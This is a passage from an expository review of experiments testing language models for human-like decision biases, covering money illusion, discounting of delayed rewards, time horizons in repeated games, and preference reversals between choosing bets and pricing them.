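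The mistake would be easiest to make in Arabic and Chinese, where the prompt lists penalties but then sets the goal of maximising a reward. Han and colleagues kept this flaw so that their prompts would match an earlier study, but it limits comparisons between languages. For example, Grok's cooperation rate had a range of 86 points in English and 38 in Chinese, and the wording of the goal could account for some of that gap. Each language also had only 40 games per scale and model, which makes the ranges noisier. Comparisons between scales within one language are safer because the wording was the same at every scale.

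### Units and inflation

A change of units is in one respect a cleaner test than a change of scale. Diminishing value might justify treating a payoff of 500 points differently from one of 5, but it cannot justify treating $5 differently from 500 cents, because they are the same amount. Inflation that raises all prices and incomes by the same percentage is similar, because everyone can still afford the same things. Money illusion is the tendency to judge amounts by their face value (nominal terms) instead of by what they can buy (real terms).

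*Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) tested six models on twelve scenarios from Shafir, Diamond and Tversky's 1997 study of people. The models were Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1. Each model answered every scenario ten times, each time in a new conversation, which gave 60 answers per scenario.

One scenario comes close to a pure change of scale. All salaries, benefits and prices have risen by 25%, and an armchair that you planned to buy now costs $500 instead of $400. In 67% of the models' answers and 55% of people's, the likelihood of buying the armchair did not change. It fell in all the models' other answers. In 30% of the models' answers and 43% of people's, the owner of a desk whose price had risen by the same amount was more likely to sell it. The scenario does not mention savings, though, and someone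 whose savings had not kept up with inflation would have a good reason to postpone buying an armchair.

Another scenario changes the wording of a business contract. A seller of computer systems can either fix a price of $1,200 now or charge the market price on delivery in two years, when inflation is uncertain. The table shows the share of answers that favoured the market price.

| Wording | Models | People |
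|---|---|---|
| Real terms | 100% | 81% |
| Neutral | 72% | 54% |
| Nominal terms | 60% | 59% |

The models' answers shifted by 40 points between real and nominal wording, nearly twice as much as people's. But only the wording in real terms explains that the seller's costs will rise with inflation, so that charging the market price keeps real profit about the same. The shift may therefore partly reflect this extra information rather than a failure of description invariance.

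The models did well when the question had a clear economic answer. In one scenario, Ann gets a 2% raise with no inflation, while Barbara gets a 5% raise with 4% inflation. When asked who was better off in economic terms, the models chose Ann 98% of the time, while 71% of people chose her. When asked who was happier, the models chose Barbara 53% of the time. Ciganovic and colleagues treat this as a sign of money illusion, but it could also be a sensible prediction, because Barbara may well be happier with her raise if people suffer from money illusion.

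These results are exploratory. The percentages pool six models, so a figure of 60% could mean that every model gave mixed answers, or that most models always gave one answer and the rest always gave the opposite. Some answers mentioned money illusion or cited the original study, which suggests that the material was in the models' training data.

### Stated probabilities and experienced outcomes

A prompt can give the odds directly, such as a 10% chance of losing 10 points, or it can show the results of earlier choices and leave the model to work out the odds. People who read the probabilities tend to give rare events too much weight, as prospect theory assumes, while people who learn from outcomes usually choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

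The gap is not always a violation of description invariance, because experience can provide less information than a description. An event with a 10% probability has a 35% chance of never appearing in ten results. A description and an outcome history are equivalent only if the history reveals the true odds.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, studied learning from outcomes in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people. Each participant chose between the same two options 100 times, without knowing the odds, and saw after every choice what both options had paid. In two of the four tasks, one option always paid nothing and the other was a gamble:

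| Gamble | Average payoff | Models choosing it | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +1, 10% chance of −10 | −0.1 | 74% to 90% | 71% |
| 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of +10 | +0.1 | 14% to 49% | 28% |

Both models and people mostly took the gamble that loses on average and avoided the one that wins on average. Underweighting a rare event would produce these choices, but so would the square-root values from the disease problem. With those values, a loss of 10 feels only about 3.2 times as bad as a loss of 1, so the first gamble looks attractive even with the right probabilities. The second looks unattractive for the same reason.

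The models usually chose whichever option had paid more in the previous round. This rule matched 78% to 91% of their choices, depending on the model and the format of the history, compared with 67% of people's choices. A player who always followed it would take the first gamble about 90% of the time and the second about 10%. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the gamble for one round and then largely returned to it. People, by contrast, were least affected by a rare event three rounds after it happened, and then became more sensitive to it again.

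The researchers also displayed the history in two formats. One left the earlier rounds in the conversation, and the other added a complete list of them to every new prompt. In a task where one option was never worse than the other and often better, Gemini chose the better option 67% of the time in the conversation format and 96% with the list. For GPT-4o mini, the shares were 59% and 77%. Both formats gave the model the same kind of record, so this comparison is closer to a frame effect than the human description-experience gap is. How much the list helped varied by task, and even with it the models often followed the latest result instead of the average.

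Horowitz and Plonsky's study shows how models learn from outcomes, but they did not run the same tasks with stated probabilities, so it does not measure the gap between choices based on outcome histories and choices based on stated probabilities. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared the two and found a small gap in frontier reasoning models but a large one in most of the open models.

### Why did rescaling leave some gambling tasks unchanged?

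In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rescaled the scores in two gambling tasks and found that GPT-4o's behaviour stayed qualitatively the same. This result seems to contradict the prisoner's dilemma study.

In Li and colleagues' version of the Iowa Gambling Task, a player opens one of four treasure chests in each of 80 rounds. Two chests give large rewards but lose points in the long run because of larger penalties. The other two give smaller rewards but gain points in the long run. Li and colleagues halved or doubled every score, or added 100 or 200 points to it. After each of these changes, GPT-4o still favoured the profitable chest with rarer penalties over the profitable chest with more frequent ones.

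The Cambridge Gambling Task shows ten boxes of two types, with a coin hidden in one box. The player guesses which type of box holds the coin and bets between 5% and 95% of their points. The researchers multiplied the scores by 5 or 10, or added 100 or 200 to them. GPT-4o still chose the more common type, and its bets still changed little as the odds improved.

The studies disagree partly because they define "unchanged" differently. Li and colleagues checked whether the overall pattern stayed the same, while the permutation test checks for any change in the cooperation rate. By the looser standard, three of the five models in the prisoner's dilemma were also stable, since Claude and Qwen stayed below 50% cooperation at every scale and Gemini stayed above it. Only GPT and Grok showed reversals. The gambling study also ran each version only ten times, so it could have missed modest shifts.

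The gambling tasks also used much less extreme factors, between 0.5 and 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, much of the change happened at a factor of 1 or below, and no model's cooperation rate differed by more than 7 points between factors of 1 and 10. The less extreme factors may not be the whole explanation, though, because Grok's cooperation rate rose from 63% at a factor of 0.5 to 91% at a factor of 2, both within the range the gambling tasks used.

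The gambling tasks also have the same better and worse answers at every scale. The more common box is always the better guess, just as a low credit score always fails a fixed rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, reducing a player's own penalty conflicts with reducing the pair's combined penalty, and models tend to be more sensitive to irrelevant details when they are nearly undecided. The size of the bets is harder to explain by a clearly better answer, since GPT-4o bet moderately even though the highest bet maximises the expected score. Its steady bets are therefore better evidence of invariance than its steady guesses. However, the bets were percentages, so the list of options was the same at every scale.

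The answer format may also matter. Li and colleagues required a written reason before every choice, whereas the models in the prisoner's dilemma produced only about two tokens per decision, enough to name an option but not to compare the penalties.

The choice of model cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o responded to the scale when Huynh and colleagues had it play the prisoner's dilemma. Running that game with the same model and factors, once asking the model for written reasons and once not, would show whether the difference comes from the task or from how the model had to answer.

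## Delays, dates and time horizons

Payoffs also differ in when they arrive. A discount function is a rule for how much less a reward is worth the later it comes, and most research uses one of two. For a reward of amount A that arrives in d days,

exponential value = A × δ^d and hyperbolic value = A/(1 + kd).

The exponential function is the steady discounting described earlier, with δ slightly below 1. In the hyperbolic function, k sets how steeply the value falls at first, and each further day removes a smaller proportion than the day before. If k is 0.05, waiting from today until tomorrow lowers the value by about 5%, but waiting from day 30 to day 31 lowers it by only about 2%. The hyperbolic function usually describes people's choices better.

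### How a shared delay reverses a choice

Suppose someone can choose between $100 on one date and $110 three days later. The table gives the value of each payment under both functions, first with the $100 available today and then with both payments delayed by 30 days.

| Discount function | Timing | Value of $100 | Value of $110 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | Today or in 3 days | 100 | 110/1.15 ≈ 95.7 | $100 |
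| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | In 30 or 33 days | 100/2.5 = 40.0 | 110/2.65 ≈ 41.5 | $110 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.96 | Today or in 3 days | 100 | 97.3 | $100 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.96 | In 30 or 33 days | 29.4 | 28.6 | $100 |

With the hyperbolic function, the preference reverses once the shared delay is longer than ten days. It never reverses with the exponential function, because adding t days to both delays multiplies both values by δ^t. The payment that was worth more is therefore still worth more, for any amounts, any gap between the payments and any δ.

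Exponential discounting can still shift the choice shares. In the table, the gap between the two exponential values shrinks from 2.7 to 0.8. If the same amount of random noise affects every choice, the smaller gap brings the shares closer to 50% without crossing it. So if a researcher adds a delay and the share choosing $100 falls from 80% to 60%, exponential discounting could still explain the result.

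### When a change of timing should matter

Changing how a prompt describes time tests description invariance only if the events still happen at the same times.

| Change | Example | Should the choice stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Date instead of delay | "On 17 October" instead of "in six months" | Yes, if today is 17 April and the prompt says so |
| Zero payments stated | "$100 today and $0 in three days" instead of "$100 today" | Yes |
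| Same delay added to both options | 30 or 33 days instead of today or 3 days | Only with a constant discount rate |
| New horizon | Money needed within two years instead of ten | No, because a different option may now be best |

*Four Score and Seven Years from Now* reports that people discount the future much less when they read a calendar date than when they read the matching delay. Psychologists call this the date/delay effect. Dates also made the estimated discount function much less hyperbolic. The same person could therefore seem to discount hyperbolically in a study that uses delays and almost exponentially in one that uses dates.

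The test needs extra care with a language model, which does not know today's date unless the prompt or the software supplies it. Without that date, "on 17 October" could mean tomorrow or next year. Even the unit of a delay may matter. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses "in 365 days" instead of "in a year" because the second phrase has calendar associations. This was a precaution, not an experiment, so the paper does not estimate how much the unit changes a model's choices.

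People tend to be more patient when the zero payoffs are stated, which is known as the hidden-zero effect. One possible justification resembles the "at least" reading of the disease problem. "$100 today" does not strictly rule out another payment later, while "$100 today and $0 in three days" does.

### Which human effects appear in models

*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found the hidden-zero effect in language models, and two other effects well known in people. In the magnitude effect, larger amounts make people more patient, so someone might take $10 today over $15 in a year but wait a year for $1,500 rather than take $1,000 today. In the sign effect, people discount future losses less than future gains.

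Of these three, only the hidden-zero effect clearly violates description invariance. Tests of the magnitude effect change the outcomes themselves, and a consistent person could show the effect. Someone who would give up $6 to avoid the bother of waiting for a payment would not wait for an extra $5 but would wait for an extra $500. A gain and a loss are also different outcomes, so treating them differently is a violation only if the same outcome is described as a gain in one case and a loss in the other.

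The models in this study also differed from people by discounting exponentially and by not showing the decimal effect, in which people are more patient about amounts like $25.12 than about round ones like $25.00. The study argues that these differences show models are not just repeating published findings from their training data. The exponential discounting is the better evidence, because hyperbolic discounting is one of the most famous results in the field and a model imitating the literature would be expected to show it. The decimal effect is obscure enough that a model might never have learned about it.

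### From impatient models to patient ones

In the first detailed tests, models were much less patient than people. Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and more tokens one month to three years later (*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*). The extra tokens amounted to interest of 5% to 200% a year. At the top rate, a model that waited the full three years would get 27,000 tokens.

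GPT-3.5's choices depended on the length of the delay but not on the interest rate, and a larger reward did not make it more likely to wait. It did respond to the amounts when both rewards arrived at the same time, so it seemed to compare the dates first and use the amounts only to break ties. GPT-4 responded to the interest rate. Asking it to explain its reasoning before choosing made it more patient, but still less patient than people.

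Goli and Singh also asked the questions in 22 languages. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future in the present tense, than in languages such as English, which usually mark it with a word like "will". This is a frame effect if the translations left the options unchanged, which is harder to guarantee because GPT itself translated the prompts.

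These results are now mainly of historical interest. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models released between 2024 and late 2025. Each model chose on behalf of a user between $100 right now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and gave its reasons. For the one-year delay, the larger sum rose from $101 to $120 in steps of $1. The researchers ran every question 20 times, with each option first in half of the runs, and estimated the interest rate that best matched the choices. The overall rates ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

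They also measured how closely the choices followed a single rate. A model that always switched from $100 to the larger sum at one amount would score 1 for reliability, and a model that chose at random would score about 0.5. Overall scores ran from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models. When the prompt specified which interest rate to use, the 15 models tested this way gave the right answer at least 94% of the time, so they could do the arithmetic.

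To check whether wording affected the results, Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names. The name explained 0.3% of the variation in the interest rates, and which of the six models was used explained 97.9%. But a name is a minor detail unrelated to time or money, so this result does not show that the rates would stay the same if dates replaced delays.

### One model, two very different discount rates

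*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) reports how models answered a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and more money later. The Claude and Gemini models tested had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016 per day, compared with 0.013 for a group of people. This means $100 today is worth about the same as $105 in 30 days at the models' rate, and $139 at the human rate.

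They then took the same 27 questions and varied the later amount, up to 20 times the amount available today, until the answer flipped. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, had a discount rate k of 0.0025 on the questionnaire. The k values calculated from the flip points had a median of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076. The model therefore looked about five times as patient as people on the questionnaire, but less patient than people when measured by its flip points.

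Qwen3-4B's choices were stranger when it reasoned in writing before answering. The search found a flip point in 26 of the 27 questions when the model answered directly, but in only 10 when it reasoned first. In one question, it took $31 today over $620 in a week. When the later sum was $85, it mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait. Sometimes the model's answer contradicted its reasoning. Offered $47 today or $924 later, it argued for taking the $47 and did so. When the later sum was $925, it gave nearly the same argument but chose to wait.

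The flip points are probably less reliable than they look. The search halves the range of possible amounts after every answer, so it depends on the model having one threshold and answering consistently on either side of it. A single inconsistent answer near the start sends the search into the wrong half. Repeating each question and finding the amount at which the choice share reaches 50% would be slower but much more reliable.

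### Exponential, hyperbolic or neither?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used this safer kind of method. Models chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted a curve to a model's choices to find the sum it valued as much as $1,000 now, then used those sums to work out its discount function. A hyperbolic function fitted GPT-4o closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. The hyperbolic function fitted larger models better.

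This contradicts the exponential discounting in *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, and other work from 2026 found no orderly discounting in some models. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the premium, the extra percentage that the later payment offers. Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on required a smaller premium for longer delays, the opposite of what any ordinary discount function implies. The larger Qwen3-8B required a larger premium for longer delays, although it discounted little over short periods. Rios-Sialer and colleagues likewise concluded from their search for flip points that the two Qwen3 models had no stable discount function.

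The studies disagree partly because they included different models. Mazeika and colleagues excluded from their main analysis any model whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve, so their result applies only to models that discount in an orderly way and cannot show how many do. The disorderly results come mostly from small Qwen models. If orderly discounting develops with model size, both findings could be right.

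The methods also differ in what they can detect. Tak and colleagues fitted a formula in which the premium needed to keep a model indifferent changes linearly with the delay. This formula can show that a model responds to delay in the wrong direction, but it cannot distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. For patient models, the two are hard to distinguish by any method. At about 5% a year, a reward five years away keeps 78% of its value under exponential discounting and 80% under hyperbolic.

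Fish and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison because they include GPT-4o and give a separate interest rate for each delay. With exponential discounting, the rate would be the same in every column, while with hyperbolic discounting it would keep falling as the delay grows. The last two rows are calculations for comparison.

| Implied interest rate per year | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
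|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Hyperbolic function that matches GPT-4o at 1 month | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| Constant 5.1% plus a fixed cost of $0.63 for waiting | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 5.3% |

GPT-5's discounting is close to exponential. GPT-4o's discount rate halves within six months and then stays about level, which the hyperbolic function cannot reproduce. A constant rate plus a small fixed cost for any wait fits GPT-4o much better. This calculation has two adjustable numbers, so it matches two of GPT-4o's four figures by construction, but it also comes close to the other two.

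Fish and colleagues suggest a cost of this kind, and one of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's answers supports it. The model turned down $105 in a month, writing that waiting and keeping track of the payment would cost most users more than the extra $5. A fixed cost of a dollar or so hardly matters over five years, but over one month it looks like a very high interest rate.

The hyperbolic function does not describe most of the other models either. Between one month and one year, the rate fell in 14 of the 16 models, as the function predicts, but it rose in 12 of them between one year and five years. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model whose rate fell at every step.

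It is still unclear why GPT-4o looked hyperbolic in one experiment and not in the other. Mazeika and colleagues offered up to $30,000 and recorded a forced choice, while Fish and colleagues offered at most $250 and asked the model to explain a decision it was making for someone else. Either difference could matter, because of the magnitude effect and because written reasoning influenced GPT-4 in 2023. Running both sets of amounts with both prompts would show whether the amounts, the prompts or both are responsible.

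Neither experiment tested the reversal in the worked example, because the smaller payment was always available immediately. A curve that looks hyperbolic predicts such a reversal but does not show that it occurs. Researchers could test for it directly by offering the same two payments, with the same time between them, after several different initial delays and checking whether the preferred option changes.

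### Telling a model to think about the future

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) measures how far a prompt can change a model's patience. Its metric, the Manipulability of Time Orientation, is the difference between a model's time preference when prompted to focus on the future and when prompted to focus on the present. The reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards under future-oriented prompts, but they only partly adapted their choices to the identity and location of the person they were choosing for.

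The measure helps test whether users can adjust a model's patience. A high score is not a sign of inconsistency, because a user who asks for advice with a long-term focus wants different advice from one who needs money this week. A model that gives both the same answer has ignored a relevant instruction. Measuring a frame effect would require two prompts that express the same attitude to the future in different words.

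Personas can also change a model's patience in unexpected ways. In the questionnaire data that Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite, people addicted to heroin discount the future about twice as steeply as the comparison group. But when the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the persona of someone addicted to heroin and had it reason before answering, it chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 questions. Its explanations described waiting as part of recovery. In one case it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, calling this good for impulse control.

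### Choosing rewards that arrive too late

A real change of time horizon should affect choices, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether it does in 30 models. Every prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. The prompts gave either no time horizon or one of nine, from one month to 50 years. Combining these with three reward sizes, eight descriptions of the situation, two label styles and both answer orders made 960 prompts per model.

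If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. The researchers treated money that arrives after the horizon as worthless, so they counted the $20,000 as the coherent choice. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Chose the ten-year reward: 1 / 2 / 5-year horizon | Same choice in both answer orders: 1 / 2 / 5-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55% / 82% / 92% | 23% / 65% / 83% |
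| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% / 50% / 53% | 6% / 0% / 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% / 1% / 3% | 100% / 98% / 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

Only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini made the coherent choice at least 95% of the time. Qwen3-4B mostly chose the ten-year reward, and it did so more often as the horizon grew from one year to five, even though that reward would arrive years after all three deadlines.

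Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the same model, nearly always picked the option listed first, which is the only reason it looks undecided. The size of the reward and the style of the labels made almost no difference. Earlier experiments found order bias mainly in close decisions, but here it determined almost every choice in a decision with a clear answer, which the model failed to find.

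When the prompt gave no horizon, the same model chose the ten-year reward 96% of the time and made the same choice in both orders in 92% of pairs. Its stable preference on the simple question therefore did not predict how it would handle a deadline.

Some stronger models showed the opposite pattern. Without a time horizon, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year reward in every prompt that listed it second and in 23% of those that listed it first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94% and 17%. Their averages of 62% and 55% mostly reflect a tendency to pick the second option rather than moderate patience. Order bias could also have affected the interest rates in *EconEvals*, which pools both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest reliability score in that test, 0.68 for the five-year delay, and order bias would produce a low score like this.

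Most models were also more coherent when the prompt presented the decision as a committee's or emphasised the trade-off, and less coherent when it presented a personal choice. When the prompt gave no time horizon, some models' preference for the ten-year reward varied by more than 20 points across the eight descriptions of the situation.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models were reasoning about the deadline. The models almost never chose the ten-year reward when the horizon was under ten years and almost always chose it at ten, so they could have been following a simple rule such as "under ten years, take the earlier payment". But a model that checked the delivery date would make the same choices. The better evidence for a simple rule is that the smaller Claude models chose by answer order at horizons of 20 and 50 years, when both rewards arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7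 still chose the ten-year reward at least 97% of the time at those horizons. Changing the delivery dates, for example to two and seven years, would show whether a model's switching point moves with them.

GPT-5.4 was the weaker model at long horizons, choosing the ten-year reward only 82% of the time when the horizon was 50 years. The earlier payment is better only if the user can invest it at a very high return. Turning $20,000 into $100,000 by the tenth year takes a return of about 18% a year, and turning it into $500,000 takes about 40%.

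### "Final round" or another round to come

In a repeated game, the time horizon is the chance that the players will meet again. If each round has probability p of leading to another, a payoff t rounds away has probability p^t of happening. A player who cares only about expected points should therefore discount it exponentially, with p in place of δ.

This can change the best choice completely. In one three-player game, each player can pay c points to give b points to each of the other two. Giving in the final round costs c and can bring nothing back. But suppose the others give as long as everyone does, and stop for good after anyone refuses. A player who keeps giving earns 2b − c every round, for an expected total of (2b − c)/(1 − p). A player who refuses earns 2b once and nothing afterwards. Giving is at least as good if

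(2b − c)/(1 − p) ≥ 2b, which simplifies to p ≥ c/2b.

If the benefits add up to twice the cost, giving is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 50%. "This is the final round" and "there is a 99% chance of another round" therefore describe different problems, and a model that makes a different choice in each has not shown a framing effect.

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave both versions to 21 open-weight models from seven families. Each family had a base model trained only to predict text, one trained on demonstrations of good answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. The models received either the same invented history of earlier rounds or no history, and made one decision in round 41. The table shows average rates of cooperation in six games and, for the traveller's dilemma, the average claim on a scale from 0 to 100.

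| Game | What counts as cooperating | Final round | 99% chance of another | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common resource | Taking less from a shared resource | 43.9 | 59.0 | +15.1 |
| Donation | Paying to benefit the others | 61.0 | 64.0 | +3.0 |
| Volunteer | Paying for a benefit that everyone gets | 78.3 | 81.3 | +3.0 |
| Assurance | Joining a project that needs enough people | 72.9 | 75.1 | +2.2 |
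| Trust | Investing, or returning a share | 73.9 | 75.4 | +1.5 |
| Public goods | Contributing to a shared pool | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Making a high claim | 53.2 | 40.7 | −12.6 |

Only the changes in the common resource game and the traveller's dilemma are large compared with the variation between the seven families, and cooperation rose in the first game but fell in the second. The prospect of more rounds made models take less from the common resource, and this effect grew with training, from 6 points in the base models to 25 in the most heavily trained ones. In the traveller's dilemma, the player with the lower claim gets a bonus and the player with the higher claim pays a penalty. The group benefits when everyone claims high, and future rounds should make high claims easier to sustain, but the models lowered their claims.

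In the public goods game, the average combines a rise of 2.5 points after training on demonstrations with a fall of 3.9 points after the later training. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, given how much the families differed.

The two prompts differed in more than the odds of another round. The continuing version also told the models that their actions would be visible later and that the goal was to maximise long-run points. That goal may have encouraged them to compete harder in the traveller's dilemma, which would explain why their choices changed in the opposite direction to what repetition should produce. Liu and colleagues measured the combined effect of these instructions, so a further experiment would have to change them one at a time to separate their effects.

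The time horizon mattered surprisingly little in the donation game. The models gave 61% of the time in the final round, when giving could no longer earn them anything, and only 3 percentage points more often when another round was almost certain. Caring about the other players' points could justify giving in both cases.

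## Choosing an option versus naming its price

Preferences can also change when the description stays the same and only the question changes. If procedure invariance holds, someone who chooses one bet over another should also set a higher selling price for the chosen bet.

### People chose the likely bet but priced the long shot higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. Each pair had a likely bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a long shot, with a lower chance of a larger prize. In one pair, the likely bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

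In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair, with imaginary stakes. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. The table gives the share of all answers.

| | Priced the likely bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likely bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

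The students chose the likely bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price less than 12% of the time. Their ratings of how strongly they preferred the bet they chose were just as high when their prices contradicted the choice, so indifference between the bets is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

The effect persisted when people gambled with their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the test with 44 volunteers at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. When players chose the likely bet, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time, but when they chose the long shot, they priced the likely bet higher only 10% of the time.

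The casino game also included bets that lost money on average. In 76% of the cases where players chose a small chance of a big loss over a likely small loss, they offered to pay more to get rid of the bet they had chosen than the other bet. This counts against the idea that players set high prices just to keep their bets and enjoy the gamble, because that motive would have made them pay less to avoid the big loss.

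People who answer this way can lose money. Suppose someone values the long shot at $8 and the likely bet at $4 but would rather play the likely bet. They would buy the long shot for $8, swap it for the likely bet and sell that for $4, ending with no bet and $4 less. In a smaller experiment with real payoffs, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about a trading cycle like this one. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

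### Why prices follow the size of the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down for the chance of not winning it. Long shots need a larger adjustment than likely bets, and people stop too soon. In the first experiment, the students' prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while their prices for likely bets averaged 7 cents below it. One student in the real-payoff experiment defended a price by saying it was less than half the prize, then admitted ignoring the odds of winning, which were 7 in 36.

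A choice has no such starting point. In another experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the ratio between the two prizes correlated 0.55 with the number of people who priced the long shot higher, but hardly at all with the number who chose the likely bet. The sizes of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

The more general explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that people give a feature more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so people give the prize more weight when they price an option than when they choose one.

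Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested this against the possibility that people's choices are circular. Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot but prices the likely bet at $4 and the long shot at $8. The researcher can then offer a choice between each bet and a sure $6. If the person takes the long shot over $6, and $6 over the likely bet, their choices are circular and the prices are accurate. If they take $6 over the long shot, they overpriced it. Tversky and colleagues concluded that overpriced long shots were the main cause. They also used scale compatibility to explain a similar mismatch between choices and prices for delayed payments.

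Their payment rule depended only on which bet had the higher price, so participants had no reason to state exact values, according to Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* Loomes and Pogrebna instead had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sure amounts, and inferred each bet's value from those choices. With these values, most reversals disappeared. When the same people stated prices directly, under a rule that rewarded accuracy, the reversals returned strongly. This is good evidence that pricing itself distorts the ranking, although people overpriced all the bets, not just the long shots.

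### The same test on four language models

A preregistered experiment from 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 in the same way. A single author reported it on an online forum and described the accompanying paper as unfinished. The experiment used 28 pairs that each contained a likely bet and a long shot, plus eight pairs in which one bet was better in every respect. In some of the 28 pairs, the two bets had nearly equal expected values, while in others one bet's was slightly higher.

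Each pair appeared in three formats. One gave the probabilities as decimals, another gave them as fractions in a bulleted list, and the third used decimals but described the bets as things the model owned. Each model, at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, answered three questions about every pair: which bet it preferred, its selling price for the first bet, and its selling price for the second. With ten runs per question, this made 36 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 25,920 calls, each in a separate session.

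Let c be the share of runs in which a model chooses the likely bet, and v the probability that it prices the likely bet higher, with ties split evenly. If a choice and a pair of prices are drawn independently, they disagree with probability

inconsistency rate = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The c(1 − v) term covers the classic reversal, in which the model chooses the likely bet but prices the long shot higher, and the other term covers the opposite reversal. The formula is the same as for the flip rate between two frames, so it also includes sampling noise.

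In an illustrative example, a model chooses the likely bet in 80% of runs. It prices the long shot higher 60% of the time, the likely bet higher 30% of the time, and both the same 10% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly puts the long shot ahead 65% of the time and the likely bet ahead 35% of the time, so v is 0.35. The inconsistency rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the rate of disagreement between choices and prices, |c − v|, which here is 0.45. If the likely bet is chosen 80% of the time but priced higher only 35% of the time, at least 45% of the choices must disagree with the prices, however the two are paired.

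These are the averages across the four models for the decimal format:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the long shot, priced the likely bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

At the lowest setting, the classic reversal was about four times as common as the opposite one. The inconsistency rate fell in every model at the highest setting, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. Inconsistency was low in the eight pairs with a clearly better bet, so the models were not simply failing to compare bets. Formatting problems are also an unlikely cause, since the author balanced the order of the bets and could read all but nine of the answers.

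Much of the improvement came from more repeatable answers. If a model always gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, the gap between its inconsistency rate and the lower bound is zero. This gap shrank from 14.2 points to 3.6, which accounts for 60% of the fall in the inconsistency rate. The other 40% came from a 7.1-point fall in the lower bound.

### How noise can separate choices from prices

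The lower bound shows that choices and prices had different shares in these runs. Noise can affect the two questions unequally, so this difference does not show that the models had two different preferences.

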